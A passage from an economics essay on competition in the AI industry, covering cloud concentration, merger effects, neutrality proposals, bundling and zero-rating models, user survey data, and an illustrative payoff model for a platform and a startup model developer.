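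Meyers and Bourreau's figures on concentration are less reassuring. The three companies had about 75 percent of the public cloud market and almost all of its new AI projects. Meyers and Bourreau expected smaller suppliers to gain as spending moved from training to inference. They also pointed out that Nvidia, which doesn't want to depend on a few large buyers, was investing in CoreWeave and giving smaller cloud companies early access to its chips. Anthropic's $10 billion contract with Volta is an example of what they hoped for, but it is less than a tenth of what Anthropic has promised Amazon.

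They worry more about the future. Cloud companies may welcome every model while they compete for new customers, then steer those customers to their own models once the market matures. They also see more danger in tying AI to a dominant product such as office software than in the supply of compute. They advise regulators to watch closely and to step in only when they have evidence of a specific problem.

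### What a merger saves and what it costs

A supplier and its customer can also merge, which removes the problem of bad service between them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model developer that merges with a company building an application on its model. The application company no longer pays a licence fee, so it keeps more of the revenue from each user and has more reason to improve the product. But it is then tied to one model, even if a better one becomes available.

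The paper's economic model has two periods. In the first, the application company can use only the original developer's model and must work to adapt it. In the second, a competitor offers another model at a low fee. Because of what the application company has learned, further adapting the original model takes less work. Adapting the competitor's model also takes less work because of what the original developer has published, such as documentation and tools.

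The figures below use the paper's illustrative values. Each unit of use brings in 5, the original developer's fee in the first period is 2.5, and the competitor's fee is 0.5. The learning effect is moderate (0.15 on the paper's scale), so without a merger the application company switches in the second period.

| | Separate companies | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the first period | 3.1 | 6.3 |
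| Use in the second period | 14.1 | 12.1 |
| Joint profit of developer and application company | 43.4 | 45.9 |
| Competitor's profit | 7.0 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus | 103.8 | 92.8 |
| Total welfare | 154.2 | 138.7 |

The merger doubles use in the first period, because the application company keeps all of its revenue of 5 per unit instead of half. In the second period, the application company has to stay with a model that is harder to adapt, so use falls. The two companies gain by merging, and users lose more than they gain. With a learning effect above about 0.17, users gain too, because experience with the original model is worth more than the freedom to leave it. Below about 0.12, merging reduces even the two companies' joint profit.

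Xu and colleagues do not model a merger between a cloud company and a model developer, but the same two effects would apply. The merged company would save the markup on compute, which was $400 per million answers in the earlier example, but its model team could no longer rent better or cheaper chips elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' model, welfare is higher when the merged company may use the competitor for part of its work. This supports Barnett's emphasis on non-exclusive contracts, which leave the developer free to rent chips elsewhere.

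They also find that when a government subsidises use of the model, the developer can raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so the application company ends up paying more than before. This happens only for some strengths of the learning effect. Cloud companies with few competitors might respond in the same way to a public subsidy for startups' compute.

### Neutrality rules and whom they protect

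Several proposals borrow from net neutrality to prevent this kind of favouritism. Ramzanali and Rajan would bar model developers from discriminating unreasonably in access, speed, price or quality between similar API customers, including the developers' own applications. Developers could still offer different tiers of service at different prices and refuse customers for reasons such as fraud or security. Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass the rule, because the FTC's power to make it could be challenged and antitrust cases are slow.

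Besanson's proposal, Neutral Inference, addresses similar issues with four obligations. Companies would have to give outside customers service close to what their own products get, keep records of how their assistants choose between their own tools and other companies', and offer fair terms to similar customers. If they reserve their most capable models for selected partners, they would have to publish their reasons and the conditions for a wider release. The rules would apply only to companies that customers depend on, that compete with those customers, that have measurably discriminated, and that are expensive to switch away from.

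Both proposals mainly protect application developers, and the companies they would restrain include OpenAI and Anthropic, which were startups a few years ago. Besanson would place Google and OpenAI under the rules and monitor Anthropic's coding business. Ramzanali and Rajan's main examples also concern Anthropic. Besides cutting off Windsurf, Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor in January 2026. xAI develops its own models, but the rule would have protected it only as a buyer of a competitor's.

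Besanson's rule about records might help model developers if it applied to assistants or cloud services that choose between models. A cloud company would then have to show how often it sent requests to its own model when a rival's was better. But neither proposal would require a cloud company to rent chips to a rival developer on the same terms as its own model team.

Lawmakers could extend neutrality to compute, but a rule requiring equal treatment of "similar customers" would help small developers least. Besanson's version allows volume discounts, and no startup buys as much as Anthropic or Google's own researchers. A cloud company could give these large buyers better prices and earlier delivery without breaking the rule. A narrower rule might help startups more, by forbidding a cloud company to move a confirmed order for chips behind one from a partner or its own model team. A regulator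 could enforce it by comparing delivery dates with contracts, without deciding which customers are similar.

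## Testing the comparison assumption by assumption

The finding of Bayat and colleagues that zero-rating tends to hurt a provider earning little per unit depends on six conditions. Some are explicit assumptions and others follow from the payoff formula:

- A rival's service costs the user more than the favoured one.
- A provider can remove that extra cost by paying a fee, which only richer providers can afford.
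- Each provider earns a fixed amount per unit of use.
- Serving one more user costs the provider next to nothing.
- Many users follow the lower price, whatever the quality.
- Each user has one access provider.

Most of these assumptions fit AI less well than they fit websites. Some of the differences help startup model developers, and others hurt them in ways that the zero-rating models leave out.

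### The extra price falls on people who would have paid

Unlike a data charge, an AI bundle makes a rival assistant look more expensive only to people who would otherwise have paid for that assistant, and few people pay for one. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of card payments by 174 million US consumers, found that about 2.9 percent of them paid for at least one of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, nearly always on a plan costing $30 a month or less. For most other people, an assistant inside a phone or messaging app competes with the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude, so neither side has a price advantage.

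But the few users who pay matter a great deal to developers. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, and about 20 percent of Anthropic's. Suppose five of a developer's 100 users pay $20 a month. If two of those five switch to a free bundle, the developer loses 2 percent of its users and 40 percent of its revenue. The Bayat model can't produce this result, because in it every user of a provider brings in the same amount.

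Businesses that buy models through an API have little use for a free consumer assistant. They pay extra for a rival developer's model only if that developer has to buy something from the platform, such as rented chips, and passes the cost on.

### Capital pays the fee, not revenue per unit

As with the Indian offers, what a developer can afford depends more on its cash and investors than on its revenue per user. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to capefearadvisors, and close to half of the spending, more than OpenAI's entire revenue, went to one supplier, Microsoft. By the standard of the zero-rating models, OpenAI was very poor, yet it could afford to give Indian users a free year.

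Anthropic has reached a similar position in a different way. Mowshowitz reads its stock-market filing as showing that the company is profitable, has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

Buying the default position on a phone depends on cash rather than margins, so a developer with heavy losses and $50 billion in the bank can do it, while a small developer with excellent margins on 10,000 customers can't. For most startups this is no better than the zero-rating result. However, one large funding round can put a startup among the developers able to buy the position, whereas a low earner in the Bayat model stays a low earner.

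Rivals can't buy some of the advantages that a bundled assistant has. The economic consultancy Fideres points out that Copilot works directly inside Microsoft's office programs, while rival assistants that connect to the same programs can mostly only read their contents. Microsoft doesn't sell rivals the same integration.

### Revenue per unit falls when rivals are cheap

In the Bayat model, a provider that loses half of its users still earns as much as before on each unit the others consume. AI prices are not fixed in this way. The economist Jason Furman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), cites an analysis in which the price of performance equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (fragments of words). He credits easy switching, which forces companies to pass their gains on to users. The standard subscription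 has also stayed at $20 for three years while the product has improved greatly.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found an even steeper price fall, of about a thousandfold, for models that were the best available in 2023. But the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models. A developer can therefore maintain its revenue per token only if it keeps releasing better models. A startup that can't pay for its next training run has to sell an ageing model at a fraction of the old price.

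Flat subscriptions also make the comparison difficult. A content provider in the Bayat model always welcomes extra use because each unit earns the same amount, but extra use on a flat subscription adds cost without adding revenue. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in 10 cents a question when asking 200 questions, and 2.5 cents when asking 800. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) quotes Yumei Dou, an investor in AI companies, who says flat subscriptions are "squeezed from both sides" because close substitutes cap the price while use per customer surges.

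Egan and colleagues estimate that people's preferences for a particular provider are weak compared with their taste for AI in general, and that people increasingly see the services as substitutes. They conclude that consumers will receive a large share of the value these services create, unless one developer's quality becomes much higher than the others'. That would be harder on a company that sells only AI than on a platform, which can make its money from phones, advertising or office software.

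### Every answer has a cost

By either of two estimates, Anthropic's cost of answering customers is far from zero. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion. That is 55 cents per dollar of revenue, but the expense covers more than inference, so it overstates the cost of the answers. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts the margin at 85%, and if that is what remains after running the models for customers, the cost is nearer 15 cents.

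A free offer that attracts millions of people can therefore lose a developer money. The platform also pays for every answer it gives away, so it has a reason to ration its free assistant or run it on a lighter model, as Google now does with the free version of Gemini. That leaves some room for a startup to sell something better.

Costs are also unequal when a startup has to rent its chips at a markup, whereas all providers in the Bayat model have the same costs.

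### Following the free offer

Business buyers behave very differently from the followers in the Bayat model, who take anything that is free. Demirer and colleagues compared models with the same benchmark scores on OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies buy access to many models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed ones, yet their share of use stayed below 30 percent. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use.

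That second figure probably understates how much price matters, because it compares different models and cheap models are often weak. Demirer and colleagues also looked at day-to-day price changes among companies selling the same model, and found that a 10 percent cut was associated with slightly more than 10 percent extra use. Buyers seem to compare prices for a model they have chosen, but they don't seem to accept a different model just because it is cheap.

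OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and predicts that large companies that have built and tested their systems around one model will switch more slowly. Price may be becoming more important to those companies too. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that customers were becoming aware of how much they spend on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

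Consumers also don't simply settle for the assistant they are given. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and asked which assistants they had used in the past month and which one they used for most of their tasks. The last column below divides each assistant's figure for the second question by its figure for the first.

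| Assistant | Used in past month | Main assistant | Users who make it their main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Meta AI comes free inside several of the world's most popular apps, but very few of the people who try it come to rely on it. ChatGPT also has a free version, so the competition is mostly between free products, and quality and habit decide it. Gemini's much better result suggests that wide distribution helps a good assistant. The survey covers only the United States, where WhatsApp matters less than in Brazil or India, and some people may not count a search box in a messaging app as an assistant.

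The survey also included an experiment in which price was the main reason for 38 percent of choices between hypothetical plans. The plans differed only in price and in how they handled data and advertising, so the experiment doesn't show whether people care more about price than about model quality.

Bundles may have more influence when someone other than the user chooses the tool. Webster (2026), in *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose*, reports a survey in which Copilot leads at work but loses that lead once workers can choose. In Zou's data, individuals bought 28 percent of paid Copilot plans with their own money, and employers or schools provided the rest. Individuals bought 79 percent of paid ChatGPT plans. A startup that wants to replace Copilot in an office has to persuade the employer, who has already paid for it.

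### Several assistants, and less loyalty to each

A mobile customer normally has one operator, so a content provider that the operator disadvantages can't reach that customer's phone through another mobile network. An AI user can open a competing service in a browser. Many people also use more than one AI service, although estimates of how many differ widely.

Adding up the past-month figures for all eight assistants in Zou's survey gives an average of 2.9 assistants per user. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found a similar figure, 2.8 over six months, among 170 active users recruited mostly from technology forums. By contrast, *Dream machine* (2026) repeats earlier findings that fewer than 10 percent of ChatGPT's users visited a competitor for most of the year, and that 9 percent of consumers paid for more than one subscription.

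Much of the difference probably arises because many people try an assistant without coming to rely on it. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only 43 percent regularly used different assistants for different kinds of task. Asked to name their main assistant for each of six kinds of task, respondents named about one and a half different assistants on average.

*Contested Ground* (2025), which includes a survey of business use, finds that companies also deal with several suppliers at once, probably because they fear being locked in. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90 percent of their use to a single model. The second supplier may be more of an experiment or a reserve than a real competitor.

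Multi-homing protects a startup because users can add a free assistant without giving up the startup's. But Egan and colleagues find that paying for several services has become less common as the services have grown more alike. Once one assistant can do everything, a second is worth less, and a free one may be enough.

Only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers were still with the same provider after a year, and switching rose when a major new model came out. A newcomer that launches a better model can therefore win customers in weeks, but it may not keep them long enough to fund its next one.

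Platforms can hold on to users in a way that startups can't easily copy. Lisa describes Google's Personal Intelligence, which since the start of 2026 has connected Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. An assistant that can already draw on someone's bookings and emails is harder to leave than one that only answers questions. Fideres expects companies' workflows to tie them to one model in a similar way, but thinks AI could also make those workflows easier to convert for a rival.

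### What became of the independent developers

OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the largest developers without owning a phone system, a messaging app or an office suite. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users in June 2026. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives it over four-fifths of all visits to six chatbots that September. The two shares may differ because one counts users and the other counts visits. Someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times a month and Gemini twice counts as one user of each, but adds thirty visits to ChatGPT's total and two to Gemini's. On either measure, Google's enormous distribution has not displaced ChatGPT.

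These two successes may not predict how later startups will do. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, before any platform was giving away a comparable assistant, and early users seem to be loyal. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor.

Anthropic grew mainly by selling to businesses, where free consumer bundles matter least. Its consumer strength is in coding, a specialised task. Zou finds that Claude is the main assistant for 33 percent of coding tasks, against 7 percent of users overall. Among people who know Claude but don't use it, 41 percent rank it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. Some of that gap must come from people choosing an assistant they already trust. If the rest comes from experience, a newcomer's main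 problem is getting people to try its product, and a bundle solves that problem for the platform's assistant.

Like Inflection, the smaller developers Adept and Character.AI did not last as independent competitors. Also in 2024, Amazon hired Adept's founders and Google hired Character.AI's. Both startups continued with narrower businesses, and Character.AI turned to other companies' models instead of training its own from scratch. These changes came before the Indian offers and before Microsoft added Copilot to its home subscriptions, so free bundles are unlikely to have been the main cause. The cost of training models against much richer competitors is a better explanation.

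Demirer and colleagues counted 43 companies and groups offering models at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most of the newcomers specialised in open-weight models, while the number of closed-model developers hardly changed. This growth supports ICLE's argument that AI is unlike earlier platforms, but entry is weaker evidence than survival. In Fideres' figures, the combined share of the three leading consumer assistants rose from about 85 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026, and in Zou's survey Perplexity and DeepSeek were each the main assistant of about 1 percent of users or fewer.

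A startup can lose share in this way and still grow if its market is growing fast, but that protection ends when market growth slows. University of Maryland's *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* summarises a study of app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category, and there was little evidence that the leading assistants took users from one another. The Bayat model, by contrast, has an almost fixed number of users, so one provider's gain is mostly another's loss.

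### Models that anyone can run

No platform can keep an open-weight model off the market, because the model's developer has published the trained parameters. Competition to supply these models is also strong. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies selling inference in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, with more than 20 of them offering some of the same models. This competition is a safeguard for application developers, who can threaten to leave any supplier that treats them badly.

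Publishing a model's weights solves a startup developer's access problem but not its revenue problem, because other companies can run the model without paying the developer. Competition among those companies pushes the price towards the cost of inference, leaving little to pay for training.

Open-weight models also compete with startups' closed models. If an equally good open model sells for 10 cents where the startup charges a dollar, customers have the same reason to leave as when a platform gives its assistant away. A ban on free bundles would not remove this pressure. The platform itself could even add to it by putting someone else's open model into its product, without paying to train one.

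Buyers still prefer closed models, which shows that the pressure has limits. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*. They tested six open models on competing hosts and found that quality, speed and availability varied sharply for the same model. One host's version was nearly normal on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning problems. Hosts that charged more were faster, but not reliably better. A startup that runs its own closed model can at least promise that customers will get the model it tested.

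### The payoff with a serving cost and a platform fee

The single-network example from the Bayat model can show how these differences combine. A platform and a startup replace the two content providers. The baseline shares stay the same, and α and c are still 0.5.

Both companies earn q = 1 per unit of use, so neither is a low earner. The example adds two quantities. Each unit costs k = 0.3 to serve, which lies between the two estimates for Anthropic. The startup must also pay the platform a fee f per unit if it wants its model to be free to users on the same terms as the platform's own. With X as the share of people who use the startup's model, its payoff is

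- c·(q − k)·X if it stays out, and
- (q − k − f)·X if it joins.

Before the bundle, each company reaches half of the market and makes 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.175. After the platform bundles its own model, the startup keeps 25 percent of users if it stays out and has 52.8 percent if it joins. The last two rows assume that the free bundle also cuts the startup's revenue per unit to 0.5.

| Situation | Startup's payoff | Platform's payoff |
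|---|---|---|
| No bundle | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Bundle, startup stays out | 0.088 | 0.525 |
| Bundle, startup joins free | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| Bundle, startup joins at a fee of 0.45 | 0.132 | 0.607 |
| Bundle, startup joins at a fee of 0.53 | 0.090 | 0.649 |
| Revenue falls to 0.5, startup joins free | 0.106 | 0.369 |
| Revenue falls to 0.5, startup stays out | 0.025 | 0.525 |

The bundle leaves the startup worse off once the fee passes about 0.37, and the startup does not enter if the fee is above about 0.53. As fractions of the startup's margin, q − k, these limits are the same as the fractions of revenue in the original example. For a startup that rents chips at a markup and has a serving cost of 0.5, the limits are lower, at about 0.26 and 0.38.

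The platform would rather sell access than keep the startup out if it can charge more than about 0.29. Its best fee is just under 0.53, which leaves the startup with about half its original payoff. The operator in the sponsored-data example does much the same to the richer provider.

The startup loses here even though it earns as much per unit as its rival. In the original model, a data charge applied to both providers and hurt the one with less revenue to cover it. Here one company pays the fee to the other, so a startup can lose for the same reason whether its revenue per answer is high or low. A rule that helped only low earners would not protect startups with high revenue per answer.

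Free access removes the harm to the startup only if its revenue per unit stays above about 0.63. If revenue doesn't fall, free access more than doubles the startup's payoff, from 0.175 before the bundle to 0.369. If revenue per unit falls to 0.5, the payoff is 0.106, about 40 percent less than before the bundle. Access is still worth having, since the startup would make only 0.025 outside the bundle.

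If each user brings in a fixed amount, as on a flat subscription, and free access doubles use, revenue per answer falls by half without any price cut. The startup's total is then the same 0.106. Equal access to a platform therefore helps a developer that charges by use, or earns from advertising on each answer, much more than one that depends on flat fees.

These payoffs exclude the cost of training. If training costs the startup 0.12 in the same units, it makes a profit of 0.055 before the bundle and a loss of 0.014 afterwards with free access and the lower revenue. All the numbers are invented, and the assumed share of users who follow the free offer, one half, is probably too high for AI. If only a fifth do, staying out reduces the startup's payoff by 20 percent instead of 50, as long as its revenue per unit doesn't fall.

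The four kinds of bundle fit the original conditions in different places:

| Condition | Subscription with a phone plan | Assistant in a messaging app | Assistant built into software | Cloud company's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival costs the user more | Only if the user wants a paid tier | No; WhatsApp's fee fell on the rival company | Only if the user wants a paid tier | Often, because the rival passes on the markup on chips |
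| Only rich firms can pay the fee | Yes, though capital matters more than revenue | Few could pay for long, rich or not | Yes for default placement on phones; office integration is not for sale | No placement fee, but big buyers get better terms |
| Fixed revenue per unit | No | No | No | No |
| Near-zero serving cost | No | No | No | No |
| Users follow price more than quality | Partly; rivals also have free versions | Weakly, to judge by Meta AI in the US | Partly; employers often choose | Weakly; buyers often pay more for a preferred model |
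| One access provider | Usually one operator, but it carries every assistant | One owner controls the app, but users can leave it | No; rivals work in a browser | No, but moving is costly and chips can be scarce |
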